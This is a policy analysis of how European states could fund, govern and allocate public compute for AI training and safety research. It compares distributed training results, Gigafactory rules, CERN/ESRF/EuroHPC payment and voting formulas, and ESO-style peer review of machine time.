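Several teams have recently trained single models on GPUs at different sites. Most used some version of DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for perhaps a hundred steps before the sites combine their changes. Synchronising once every hundred steps cuts the traffic a hundredfold. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the combined model may learn less from the same text.

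Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, ran the test closest to Europe's situation. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on Snellius in the Netherlands, LUMI in Finland and Frontier in the United States, up to 7,400 kilometres apart. They measured its perplexity, which scores how well it predicts unseen text (lower is better). Training on Snellius alone gave a perplexity of 28.2 after 5 hours and 41 minutes. Snellius and LUMI together gave 37.5 after 19 hours and 48 minutes. The run with all three reached 34.7, but LUMI and Frontier dropped out partway and Snellius finished alone.

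Two sites were thus much slower than one and produced a worse model. Part of the trouble was that Snellius has faster GPUs than LUMI. In an early configuration, Snellius spent three-quarters of each round waiting, until the team gave it more work per round and cut the idle time to 8 per cent. Exchanging the models and saving a backup took about 110 seconds a round. That was 32 per cent of the running time with 100 steps between exchanges and 3 per cent with 2,000, but longer gaps let the copies of the model drift further apart.

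Queues were the other difficulty. Each supercomputer starts jobs when it has room, so no operator can make all three start together. The team wrote software that lets sites join and leave during training and hands out the text in small blocks. During one run of almost 24 hours, sites left four times. Only 1.2 per cent of the blocks were returned unfinished for any site to pick up, and none was lost or used twice. In one projection, Snellius finished the entire job in 38 hours, less than the 40-hour queue at LUMI, so for a small model the best use of a second machine may be to train a second model.

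Google has had better results with its own hardware. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) split training among eight groups of chips that did not wait for one another. Models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters did about as well on benchmarks as models trained in the standard way. With two data centres, and chips busy 90 per cent of the time, the method needed a link of about 3 gigabits per second, compared with 183 for standard training. Google DeepMind (2026) also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

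The larger models may explain some of the difference, because Douillard and colleagues found that the method compares better with standard training as models grow. The penalty that Palanciyan and colleagues measured could therefore overstate the loss for a model of useful size. But Google also controlled every chip, wrote all the software and did not have to queue at rival facilities. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) describes the opposite situation, in which the institutions that own the GPUs have firewalls and incompatible software, and no single operator is in charge. European computing centres are somewhere in between, because they cooperate but each sets its own rules.

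Other groups have trained models over the open internet. In *Agora* (2026), 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model in 40 days that came close to a centrally trained reference. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each contributor needed at least eight high-end NVIDIA GPUs, and the software compressed every exchange more than 146-fold. The team had to change its training schedule partway through because fewer contributors took part than planned.

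| Run | Parameters | Where the GPUs were | Compared with training in one place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palanciyan and colleagues | 0.6 billion | Three public supercomputers in Europe and the US | Slower, with clearly worse predictions |
| *Agora* | 8.6 billion | 330 contributors' machines | Close |
| Google DeepMind | 12 billion | Four US regions | No loss in Google's benchmark tests of the method |
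| Lidin and colleagues | 72 billion | Contributors' servers on the internet | Roughly level with LLaMA-2-70B, from 2023 |

Covenant-72B scored higher than Meta's LLaMA-2-70B on two of seven tests and lower on five. This is a respectable result for training over the internet, given that Meta used nearly twice as much text, but the run was still small. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, it took about 5 × 10²³ operations, which JUPITER could do in about 14 hours. Training Kimi K2.5 took about twelve times as many, and Epoch AI's speculative figure for Grok 4 is about a thousand times as many.

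Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train models over the internet has grown about twenty-fold a year since 2020, compared with five-fold for frontier models. It still thinks these training runs are unlikely to catch up this decade, mainly because their organisers would struggle to gather enough chips. It also notes that the method becomes less efficient as sites are added, and that going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computing.

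Companies can avoid that loss by laying their own fibre. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* analyses a ten-gigawatt training run across 23 American sites on a 4,800-kilometre network. Light crosses the network in 24 milliseconds, so distance alone slows training little. The sites would need links of 6 petabits per second, thirty times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Even so, the network would add less than 1 per cent to the cost of building the data centres and at most 5 per cent to the training time.

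Epoch AI nevertheless expects companies to prefer a single campus if they can get enough electricity for it, because one campus is simpler to run and suits any future training method. Meta's recent practice fits that expectation. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani et al., 2026) credits the company's Muse models to Prometheus, a gigawatt-scale supercluster. But Mark Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, has called training across data centres inevitable at that scale, in remarks collected in Lockwood's notes on *multicluster training*.

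These results weaken the case for a single site, but mostly for organisations that have already filled one. Europe's public machines are far from that point. LUMI and Leonardo together have slightly more GPUs than JUPITER, but the chips are older and would add only about 40 per cent to its peak speed. Using all three machines for a run of 10²⁶ operations would cut the time from about four months on JUPITER alone to three. On Epoch AI's estimate of the efficiency loss, splitting the run across three sites would require around a quarter more operations, which would cancel most of that saving. The three machines would do more for science if they ran separate jobs.

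### The scale rule for AI Gigafactories

EU lawmakers favored scale. The Council of the European Union describes the AI Factories as suited mainly to mid-sized models, and it expects the next generation of frontier models to need at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful Factories have.

An AI Gigafactory may have several sites, even in several countries, but only if one consortium runs it as an "integrated technical entity", the sites have very fast links between them, and at least one site reaches full Gigafactory scale by itself. If the sites are in different countries, each country needs its own hosting organisation, and the partners have to agree in advance who is liable for what. If the sites are all in one country, the EU may direct its contribution to the largest one.

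These conditions rule out a Gigafactory made of twenty medium-sized centres, which is roughly what an LHC grid for training would be. This is reasonable given the evidence on training across distant sites. A small state can still take part by connecting a smaller site to a neighbour's full-scale one, though it is hard to see what the smaller site would add to a large training run. It might contribute more by running evaluations.

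The Gigafactory conditions exceed what evaluations need. A job that fits on sixteen GPUs gains nothing from a very fast link to another country. The AI Factories and the national machines with a EuroHPC seal do not have to meet the scale rule, so states that mainly want safety research can build on that network without waiting for a Gigafactory.

### Whether CERN's history transfers to AI

Frazier argues that states probably could not repeat what they did in the 1950s to create CERN, though many proposals for a "CERN for AI" assume they could. In his account, CERN began when the will to build international institutions was unusually strong, and its founding members were only about a dozen nearby states with similar aims. Its convention limited it to fundamental research and kept it out of military work, so members had no profits to divide and few secrets to guard. Several members shut down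 national physics laboratories and sent the money and staff to Geneva.

AI differs on each of these points. Governments regard it as a source of military and economic power, and several have said they intend to lead the world in it. A useful organisation would need more members than CERN had, and probably the AI companies as well. Its purpose would also be harder to settle. Frazier asks, for example, whether it would only test models that companies submit or also develop ways to make them safer. He prefers a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which experts would meet periodically and report on the state of the research.

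AI also differs from particle physics in the competition for talent. A physicist who wanted to work with high-energy particles in 1955 had no company to join, while an AI researcher today can choose among several that pay very well and own far better equipment than any university. Frazier notes that companies have already drawn many experts away from universities.

However, Europe's physicists could also go to the United States, and CERN's founders wanted to give them a reason to stay. By the early 1990s CERN's researchers could claim that more leading American physicists worked in Europe than leading European physicists worked in the United States. CERN attracted them by owning the best machine, which a public AI laboratory is unlikely to do. Such a laboratory would have to attract people with things that companies do not offer, such as the freedom to publish and the chance to compare models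 from rival developers. Chatham House reports that Holger Hoos, a computer scientist who supports the idea, hopes it would be a "beacon" for talent, but nobody has tested whether these attractions would be enough.

The postwar moment also looks less essential because European states later founded EMBL in 1974, ELIXIR in 2013 and EuroHPC in 2018. EuroHPC is the strongest evidence, since states agreed to buy supercomputers together despite their obvious commercial and military uses. But none of these later bodies asked its members to close their national facilities. Frazier's argument is therefore strong against a single laboratory that absorbs national programmes, and much weaker against a network that leaves them in place.

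Chatham House argues in favour of building new facilities that GPUs and servers are modular, so a computing centre can grow much faster than a collider, which took CERN and its partners more than a decade to build. A consortium could start with a modest cluster, see who uses it and expand later, whereas CERN's founders had to commit to a whole accelerator before they could do any physics.

Chatham House also thinks an intergovernmental body might be well placed to broker access to companies' models, although it would depend on those companies for information. Another concern is that safety researchers in a new centre would be further from the leading developers and might notice less. Like EMBL, with its teams in Hamburg and Grenoble, a safety institute could keep its main staff in one place and station a few people near the developers whose models they study, though the developers would still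 have to give them access.

An expert panel modelled on the one for climate could well be useful, but it would assess research that other people have done. Researchers would still need GPUs to run the experiments.

### Layouts for each kind of safety work

One very large machine could technically do everything a network can, because it can run thousands of small jobs side by side, but a network has other advantages. Governments are more willing to pay for equipment in their own country, staff in more countries learn to use it, and a failure at one site does not stop everyone's work. A single machine may also leave evaluators waiting for weeks when most of its GPUs are reserved for a training run, which is a serious problem if a developer has given them only 20 working days with a model.

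A network needs engineers and security at every centre, and researchers lose time moving their software from one type of chip to another. If a developer ever agreed to put a closed model's parameters on public machines, it would have to trust every site that held a copy, so a single well-guarded site would suit that work better than a network.

| Kind of safety work | What has to be in one place | Layout that suits it |
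|---|---|---|
| Black-box tests of a closed model | Nothing of the researchers' own | A hub that maintains shared tests and deals with developers, with users anywhere |
| White-box work on a closed model | The parameters, normally on the developer's servers | Visiting teams at the developer, or one secure public site |
| Evaluating the largest open-weight models | 11 to 30 linked GPUs for each copy | A network of sites with at least a few dozen GPUs each |
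| Interpretability on those models | The same GPUs, plus tens of terabytes of storage | A network, with each project kept at one site |
| Fine-tuning many versions with a few added parameters | 11 to 30 GPUs per version | A network, with the versions spread among sites |
| Fine-tuning every parameter | 167 to 467 linked GPUs | The larger national or EuroHPC machines |
| Training many small models to compare their data | A few GPUs to a few hundred per model | A network |
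| Training a trillion-parameter model | Thousands of linked GPUs | One large machine, such as JUPITER |
| Training with 10²⁶ operations or more | Tens of thousands of linked GPUs | One full-scale site, such as an AI Gigafactory |

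## Dividing the cost and the votes among states

A single large machine and a network of smaller ones both depend on several governments paying for years. Before signing, each government wants to know how much it will owe, how much say it will have and how much computing time its researchers will get. Small states have to read the terms closely because they rarely contribute enough to negotiate changes.

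### Four legal forms

CERN and ESO are treaty organisations. The founding states of each signed and ratified a convention that gave the organisation legal personality, its own staff rules and exemption from most taxes. Setting up an organisation this way takes years. Scientists and diplomats began pressing for a European physics laboratory in 1949, and the CERN convention took effect in 1954. Astronomers from six countries called for a joint observatory in January 1954, and the ESO convention took effect in 1964.

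The ESRF is a company under French law. Governments signed a convention on its funding in December 1988, and research bodies from their countries founded the company the next month. They could move quickly because French company law already existed. Agreeing on the project took much longer. Scientists had proposed it in the 1970s, and France and Germany settled on Grenoble only in 1984.

In 2009 the EU created a legal form between these two, the European Research Infrastructure Consortium (ERIC). At least three countries apply together. One must be an EU member, and the others must be members or associated with the EU's research programme. The European Commission grants the status, so the founders need no new treaty. Each consortium writes its own payment formula into its statutes. An ERIC can also buy equipment free of VAT, which at a rate of 20 per cent would save €10 million on a €50 million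 order of GPUs.

EuroHPC is an EU joint undertaking. Seven governments declared their interest in March 2017, the Council of the European Union set it up by regulation in September 2018, and it has operated autonomously since 2020. Its first machines opened to users in December 2021, according to Wood's *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*. Any EU member, or any country associated with the EU's research or digital funding programmes, can apply to join. Wood counted 36 participating states in October 2025, and EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026) listed 38 in June 2026.

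| Legal form | Example | Time to set up | Who can join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty organisation | CERN | About five years | Any country, if all members agree |
| Treaty organisation | ESO | About ten years | Countries that the existing members accept |
| Company under national law | ESRF | Over ten years from the first proposals, but weeks for the company itself | Countries that accept the convention and take a share |
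| ERIC | SHARE, a survey of ageing | Status granted in 2011, after years as an ordinary project | EU members, associated countries and others |
| EU joint undertaking | EuroHPC | 18 months to the regulation, two more years to independence | EU members and associated countries |

The legal form explains only part of the difference in speed. EuroHPC could buy supercomputers from a manufacturer and put them in existing computing centres, while the founders of CERN and ESO had to choose a site and design instruments that nobody sold. A safety research hub could be faster still if it borrowed an existing organisation's legal personality, as ELIXIR did by operating as part of EMBL.

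A joint undertaking is quicker to set up than CERN was, but CERN's convention has no end date, while a joint undertaking depends on the EU's seven-year budgets and on the Council renewing it.

### Payment by income and payment by share

CERN charges each member according to its average net national income over recent years, so a country whose economy outgrows the others pays a larger share without any new negotiation. Members pay roughly CHF 1.2 billion a year in total, of which Germany pays about a fifth and the smallest of the 25 members pay a few tenths of a per cent each. A member's payment does not entitle it to a fixed amount of time on the accelerators.

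Each member state has one vote in the CERN Council. A budget needs the support of two-thirds of the states voting, so the seventeen smallest members, who pay between a fifth and a quarter of the total, could in theory pass a budget that the eight largest oppose. They have good reason not to try, because a large member can leave or pay less. Spain left in 1969 and returned in 1983, and a British review in 1985 recommended cutting the country's payment by a quarter.

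For public AI compute, a vote could be worth more to a small state than computing time. A group of small states that cared about safety research could propose a rule reserving, say, a tenth of the machine for it. They would have a real chance of winning the vote, though they would still need the large payers' goodwill. A country that cannot afford full membership of CERN can become an associate for as little as a tenth of the normal payment, but associates have no vote.

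The ESRF's members negotiated fixed percentages instead. Under the shares agreed when Russia joined in 2014, France paid 27.5 per cent, Germany 24, Italy 13.2 and Britain 10.5. France paid more than Germany despite having a smaller economy, probably because the synchrotron is in France, where much of the money goes to local staff and suppliers. Votes on the ESRF's council are weighted by share, with a safeguard against a few large shareholders overruling most of the others. Each country's use of the X-rays should roughly match its payments, a rule known as fair return or *juste retour*.

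Fixed shares suit countries that can afford a substantial one. The smallest countries with a full membership of their own, Spain and Switzerland, held 4 per cent each. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden shared 5 per cent through a joint body, as Belgium and the Netherlands did with 5.8 per cent. A country that wants less can become a scientific associate, which gets time but no vote. The formula also does not adjust automatically when a member wants to pay less. After Britain's share fell from 14 per cent, Russia's arrival helped to make up the difference.

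### Donated machine time in PRACE

PRACE had no common budget for buying machines. Its four hosts promised computing time worth about €400 million over the first five years, and about twenty other members paid only modest fees. The EU paid for coordination, training and software, but not for the machines.

This let PRACE start quickly, since the hosts already owned or planned the equipment. But each host paid for a machine, its electricity and its staff, and then gave some of the computing time to scientists from countries that had paid for none of it, while its own scientists waited in the queue. When its commitment ended, a host could offer less time.

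The first commitment ended in 2015, and the members took until 2017 to agree on a second programme, in which Switzerland became the fifth host. PRACE also had no straightforward way for countries without a large machine to pay for more time. The hosts had little reason to buy machines bigger than their own researchers needed, because nobody else would pay for the extra capacity.

EuroHPC answered this with co-ownership, and Wood's figures show how much of each purchase the EU has paid for.

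| EuroHPC programme | Purchase budget | EU payment | EU share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exascale machines, the largest class | €567.8 million | €283.9 million | 50% |
| First generation of large and mid-sized machines | €510 million | €240 million | 47% |
| Newer mid-range machines and upgrades | €153.1 million | €53.6 million | 35% |

The EU also pays half of the running costs of the larger machines and 35 per cent of those of the mid-range ones. This reduces another burden that PRACE hosts carried, because electricity and staff can cost as much over a supercomputer's life as the hardware. A host also cannot take back the EU's share of computing time when national budgets tighten.

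The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025) credits EuroHPC with pooling investment on a large scale. It reports that EU countries' share of the computing power in the TOP500 rose from 12 per cent in 2017 to 20.8 per cent in 2024. The rise is encouraging, but the Commission helps to run the body it was evaluating, and the figures include machines that governments and companies bought without EuroHPC.

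The other half of a large machine's price is still a lot for a small country, so Estonia, Iceland and the other states that fund LUMI split it. Each gets computing time in proportion to its payment.

The rules that the Council of the European Union adopted in January 2026 keep a version of PRACE's donations. A member state may give EuroHPC extra time on its own machines, and EuroHPC awards that time mainly to start-ups and small companies. The donated time does not count towards the money the state must pay to match EU funding, so a finance ministry has even less reason to donate than PRACE's hosts did.

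### Who pays for an AI Gigafactory

EuroHPC's supercomputers cost hundreds of millions of euros each. *High-Performance Computing AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the cost of one AI Gigafactory at €4–5 billion. The EU's whole contribution to EuroHPC under its current budget is at most €4.12 billion. Governments therefore turned to private investors for most of the Gigafactory funding.

Article 12b of Regulation (EU) 2026/150 sets out the division. The EU pays up to 17 per cent of the investment in computing equipment, and one or more participating states must pay at least as much. A private consortium covers the rest of the investment and all the running costs. The EU and the states receive access time in direct proportion to what they pay. For a machine with 100,000 GPUs and €4 billion of computing equipment, the maximum EU payment gives this result:

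| Payer | Payment | Share of the time | GPUs' worth of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | €680 million | 17% | 17,000 |
| Participating states | €680 million | 17% | 17,000 |
| Private consortium | €2.64 billion, plus running costs | 66% | 66,000 |

In the call that opened in July 2026, EuroHPC chose a guaranteed purchase of access time. Payments start only when the site is ready to operate, which must happen within 18 months of signing, and continue for five years. The regulation also allowed the EU to pay for the equipment directly and own 17 per cent of it for at least five years. If ownership had then passed to the consortium, the consortium would have owed the EU more access time in exchange for the machine's remaining value.

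Contracting for compute protects governments against paying for a machine that never works, and it spreads the cost over several budgets. But the governments own nothing when the contract ends, whereas states that had paid for a CERN-style laboratory would still have a building, a power connection and a trained staff.

The call also divides the spending into two phases and two sizes of site, according to EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026). The states must pay at least as much as the EU in each phase.

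| | Medium site (four planned) | Large site (three planned) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size in the first phase, in H100 equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| EU payment in the first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Minimum size in the second phase, in H100 equivalents | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Further EU payment in the second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

Both the 17 per cent limit and these ceilings apply. A large site would need about €5.9 billion of computing equipment to receive the full €1 billion from the EU. For the €4 billion machine in the example, the 17 per cent limit caps the EU contribution at €680 million.

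Only the first phase has firm funding, about €1 billion from the EU across all seven sites. The other €4 billion depends on the EU's 2028–2034 budget and on governments setting up a successor to EuroHPC. A state that plans its research around a share of 100,000 GPUs is therefore relying on money that no one has yet promised.

The consortium has to find customers for the two-thirds of the computing time that governments do not buy. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that the most likely large customers are the American cloud companies whose dominance the project is supposed to reduce. It also questions whether European demand will grow enough to need sites of this size.

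The contract protects the public share of the time, so a cloud company could not buy it up. Scheduling may be harder because, if a government needs thousands of GPUs at once, the consortium only has to make its best efforts to fit the job in among its other customers' work. A state entitled to 250 GPUs year-round cannot insist on using 3,000 for a month instead, even though the total hours are the same.

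### Who votes on a Gigafactory

The EU holds half of the votes on EuroHPC's governing board in decisions about Gigafactories. For the main ones, such as launching a call, approving the winners and setting the conditions for the EU's own access time, the member states share the other half. A decision needs the EU's agreement and the support of at least 55 per cent of the member states (15 if all 27 take part), with at least 65 per cent of their combined population. Small states therefore have influence mainly through the count of states, since they add almost nothing to the population total.

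A small state's votes give it less influence over the choice of sites than they appear to, because independent experts score the bids. EuroHPC JU told governments before the call that they would have no role in the evaluation, a rule meant to stop them from steering money towards consortia they favour.

States' payments matter more after a site has been selected. Each Gigafactory has a public governance body, made up of the Commission and the states that fund that site. The consortium needs this body's approval before it changes who controls the site, significantly changes the site's purpose or gives access to foreign users who might raise security concerns. When the governing board votes on decisions about this body, the states' half of the votes is divided in proportion to their payments, and a decision needs 75 per cent of all votes, including those of absent members.

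EuroHPC's tender documents give the example of two states that pay €120 million and €80 million to match €200 million from the EU. The first state would have 30 per cent of all votes and the second 20 per cent. The EU and the first state could pass a decision with their combined 80 per cent, but the EU and the second could not pass one with 70 per cent. Of the two states, only the first would therefore have a veto. A state that paid €10 million of the €200 million would have 2.5 per cent of the votes.

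None of these votes covers the daily running of the machine, which the consortium handles. States cannot vote to reserve part of the commercial capacity for safety research. They can only decide how to use the time that they and the EU have bought.

### What €10 million buys under each formula

A state with 0.25 per cent of the members' combined income, a little more than Estonia's or Latvia's weight in the EU, would have a proportional share of €10 million in a €4 billion machine with 100,000 GPUs. It could pay that sum under any of the three formulas, but the results would be quite different.

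| | Laboratory with income-scaled payments | Facility with fixed shares | AI Gigafactory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed time | None | Roughly 0.25% of the machine's time | 0.25%, or 250 GPUs' worth for five years |
| Time its researchers can compete for | The whole machine | Mostly the time that matches its share | The EU's share, up to 17,000 GPUs' worth |
| Votes | One per state, or 4% with 25 members | 0.25%, or none as an associate | About 0.7% on that site if the states pay €680 million |
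| Running costs | A further 0.25% every year | A further 0.25% every year | Paid by the consortium, which sets the price of the time |

When a laboratory scales contributions to national income but awards time on the strength of applications, a state can't be sure how much time it will get for its money. A country that pays 0.25 per cent of the cost gets four times what it paid for if its researchers win 1 per cent of the time, and nothing if their applications fail. A small country with one excellent safety group might do very well, while a country still building its expertise would keep its vote but subsidise stronger applicants from elsewhere.

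At the fixed-share facility, 0.25 per cent of the time is about 22 hours a year on the whole machine, or 250 GPUs running all year. The Gigafactory figure is the same because both formulas allocate time in proportion to money contributed. At the ESRF, shared committees award the time and fair return corrects their awards, whereas each state manages its own Gigafactory time. Its government could give all of it to safety evaluations without persuading any other member.

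For safety work, 250 GPUs is a lot. They provide about 2.2 million GPU hours a year, enough for more than forty projects like the earlier example, in which a team uses 50,000 GPU hours to fine-tune and test fifty versions of a model. A country of two million people probably does not have forty teams that could run such projects. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, however, would take the same 250 GPUs more than thirty years.

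However, the state may not get 250 GPUs. Article 12b compares payments with the cost of equipment, but under the purchase model the state pays by the hour. Using 250 GPUs for five years takes nearly 11 million GPU hours, so €10 million is enough only at €0.91 an hour or less. Cloud companies have generally charged more than that for an H100. At €2 an hour, the same payment buys 5 million hours, or about 114 GPUs for five years. EuroHPC expects large discounts in return for long commitments, and it scores bids partly on price, but there is no winning price yet.

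The state also cannot take all its time as plain GPU access. EuroHPC JU will initially buy 60 per cent of the time at large sites as hardware and development tools, and 40 per cent as ready-made services, mainly models that the site already runs. At medium sites, the split is even. The ready-made services suit public offices that want to use AI without building anything, but a researcher who wants to read a model's internal values or retrain it needs the hardware. EuroHPC JU can change the proportions by up to ten per cent in the first contracts and freely in later ones.

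If both kinds of time cost €2 an hour, the state would have about 68 GPUs' worth of hardware time at a large site, little more than a quarter of the 250 in the simple calculation. That is still enough to hold Kimi K3.1 Pro, which most university groups cannot do on their own machines.

### Buying in without hosting

Under the tender rules, participating states that do not host a Gigafactory may buy computing time from the winning sites through their own contracts. EuroHPC JU had already told states that they would keep this option if they committed money but did not end up hosting a site.

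However, a state can take part in the purchase only if it commits money under the joint procurement agreement. Eighteen member states, including Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Croatia, had signed that agreement when the call opened, according to *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity*. The nine that had not signed were Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Romania and Slovenia.

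The pledge is awkward for a country that never intended to host a site. At its June information session, EuroHPC described the pledges as money for a site in one particular country. If no site there is selected, the pledge lapses, and the state may then choose to buy computing time elsewhere. A small state would therefore be offering to support a site at home mainly to keep the right to buy computing time abroad. The pledge may be a formality for a country where no consortium plans to build, but its parliament still has to approve a commitment that could become binding.

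The matching rule creates a second difficulty. If the host state has already matched the EU's payment in full, another state's €10 million takes the total above the match. The states can then agree to reduce their payments to fit the match, or the new state's money can buy additional computing time under the EU's state aid rules, which limit subsidies to companies. In the first case the host would have to give up some of its own time, so a small state would do well to settle this with the host before the contracts are signed.

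Two or more states can also agree in advance to share the matching payment for one site. That would be the simplest way for a small country to join, and it resembles how a group of countries pays for LUMI.

A state could also host a small site as part of a project with a full-scale site in a neighbouring country. The EU then divides its payment according to the number of processors at each site. In EuroHPC's example, a site with 10,000 processors alongside one with 40,000 receives a fifth of €200 million. Its government would have to match that €40 million, but the state considered here has only €10 million, enough to match the EU's payment for about 2,000 processors. The consortium would also have to be willing to build and run a site that small, and to show that it does something useful for the large one.

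Researchers in EU member states that have not paid towards the site can still use the EU's share of its time, and public bodies get it free of charge. Their governments have already contributed through the EU budget, which comes largely from payments in proportion to national income. For these researchers, the arrangement resembles CERN's, in that they compete for a large pool of time and have no national quota. The extra €10 million buys a smaller amount of time that their own government controls.

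EuroHPC has not yet tested any of this with a signed contract. It moved the deadline for bids from 12 November 2026 to 3 December because none had arrived, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). That was weak evidence of a lack of interest, since bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days. The next extension was more revealing because its purpose was to let member states finish their budget procedures and submit their commitments. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) announced it in November, moving the deadline for the medium sites to 4 February 2027 and leaving the deadline for the large sites at 3 December.

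Matching thus makes private bidders wait for national budgets, a delay the formula does not include. The wait also leaves a little time for states that have not yet committed money to the medium sites. EuroHPC has said pledges must be firm six weeks before bids close, which would be 24 December 2026 if it keeps to that rule.

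## Allocating machine time

Whether a state buys its own share of a machine or relies on the EU's share, someone has to decide which researchers get time on it. Shared facilities allocate time through expert panels, national quotas, first-come queues and reserved shares, and most combine several. Safety researchers need a quick decision as well as a good one, because a developer may open a model to outside evaluators for only 20 working days.

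### Peer review at the European Southern Observatory

Every six months, astronomers submit about 900 proposals to use ESO's telescopes in Chile. For one semester in 2019 they requested about 23,000 hours, according to *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020). ESO offered nine telescopes, which would supply less than 15,000 hours in half a year if each observed for nine hours every night. Bad weather, maintenance and earlier commitments reduce that further.

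The main judges of proposals are the astronomers on ESO's Observing Programmes Committee. The users' representatives nominate most of them. Three members read each proposal and grade it from 1 to 5. For each telescope, ESO then drops the lowest-graded proposals, accounting for up to 30 per cent of the time requested, so that the panels can spend their meeting on the rest. At the meeting, every member without a conflict of interest grades the remaining proposals again. Observatory staff separately flag projects that the telescopes cannot carry out or that ask for the wrong amount of time. ESO then schedules the top-ranked proposal and works down the list until the time runs out, as *End-to-end science operations in the era of extremely large telescopes* (2022) describes.

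ESO allocates some time outside this ranking. Its director general can award up to 5 per cent of general observing time between rounds, for example when a star explodes and astronomers cannot wait for the next deadline. Groups that build an instrument for ESO receive guaranteed nights on it in return for their labour and money. The team that built MUSE, a spectrograph on the Very Large Telescope, received 255 nights. Chile hosts the telescopes, so ESO reserves up to 10 per cent of the time for astronomers at Chilean institutions, who compete with one another for it.

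A computing facility could copy all of this. It could grant discretionary time for testing a model that a developer releases without warning. Groups that write evaluation software for everyone could earn GPU hours, just as instrument builders earn observing nights. The facility could also reserve time for a group and still make its members compete for it, as with Chile's share.

The rankings are less reliable than the procedure suggests. *Peer-review under review* (2018) analysed about 15,000 ESO proposals graded by more than 500 referees. When one referee put a proposal in the top quarter, another referee on the panel agreed about a third of the time, compared with a quarter by chance. Two panels of six referees would agree on about 55 per cent of the top quarter, a similar share of the bottom quarter, and only about a third of each middle quarter. Panels can usually tell a very good proposal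 from a very poor one, but they rank the proposals in between little better than chance.

Referees also have too much to read. *Telescope Time Without Tears* (Merrifield and Saari, 2009) describes an ESO referee who had three weeks to assess 113 proposals, more than five a day on top of a normal university job. The paper proposes distributed peer review, in which everyone who applies for time must review a few rival applications. Because applicants have a reason to mark their rivals down, those whose rankings match the other reviewers' get a small bonus for their own application. That discourages sabotage, but it also rewards people for guessing what others will think, which could hurt unusual ideas.

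The Gemini Observatory tested the method on a small group of Canadian applicants in 2014. *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (2014) found some correlation between their ranking and the regular committee's, and the two agreed on the weakest proposals. But the applicants the committee rated highest had not taken part, so the trial could not show whether peers would recognise the best proposals. One applicant who declined to take part said they expected to win time anyway.

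ESO ran a larger trial in the 2019 semester. About 170 applicants volunteered, and each reviewed eight of the others' proposals while the normal panels judged the same ones. An algorithm compared the volunteers' past papers with the proposals to predict who knew the subject. The volunteers' rankings agreed with the panels' about as well as panels agree with one another. Panels often disagree, so that is an easy standard to meet, but ESO found no measurable loss of quality, and the method requires far less reading from each person. The volunteers may also have taken more care than applicants who were required to review.

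ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile that ESO runs with American and East Asian partners, adopted distributed peer review for a subset of its proposals in 2021. According to *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (2022), it was the first observatory to award most of its time this way. ESO now uses distributed review for shorter requests.

Distributed review would suit safety research in one respect, because few people can judge a proposal about hidden triggers in language models and most of them will also be applicants. But they would see their rivals' unpublished plans. Some proposals, such as a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, may also contain details that a facility should not send to eight competitors. The facility could send those proposals to a small vetted panel and let applicants review the rest.

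### Fair return at two laboratories in Grenoble

The ESRF and its neighbour, the Institut Laue-Langevin (ILL), which supplies neutron beams from a research reactor, also start with expert panels. They then compare the time each country's scientists have won with what the country pays. ILL calls this the national balance. It counts an experiment towards the country where the proposers work, whatever their nationality. If they work in several countries, it divides the days according to the number of proposers in each.

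Suppose a facility has 1,000 days to award. One country pays 20 per cent of the budget and wins 220 days on merit, while another pays 4 per cent and wins 20 days. To match each country's time to its share of the budget, the managers reallocate only 2 per cent of the days, replacing the first country's four weakest successful experiments, at five days each, with the second country's four best rejected ones.

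The scientific loss depends on how good those four rejected experiments are. If applicants have asked for twice the available time, the cut-off falls in the middle of the ranking, where ESO's referees barely agreed, so swapping experiments just above and just below it probably loses very little. But if the second country submitted only a few proposals and the panels put them all near the bottom, the swap replaces decent work with poor work. Panels agree more often about the bottom of the list, so the managers have good reason to believe those grades.

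A country that pays only 0.25 per cent is due two and a half days a year, half the time needed for one experiment. The managers can only balance its account over several years, and a single successful group could use up the whole entitlement. Fair return in public AI compute would guarantee a small state some machine time, but that might be enough for only one project every other year.

Another ESRF arrangement, the block allocation group, may help small groups more. Structural biology laboratories can apply together, receive a block of time and divide it among themselves. Five safety groups in five small countries could do the same with GPU hours. They would write one application instead of five, and a group that finished its evaluation early could pass its remaining hours to another.

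### EuroHPC's access modes

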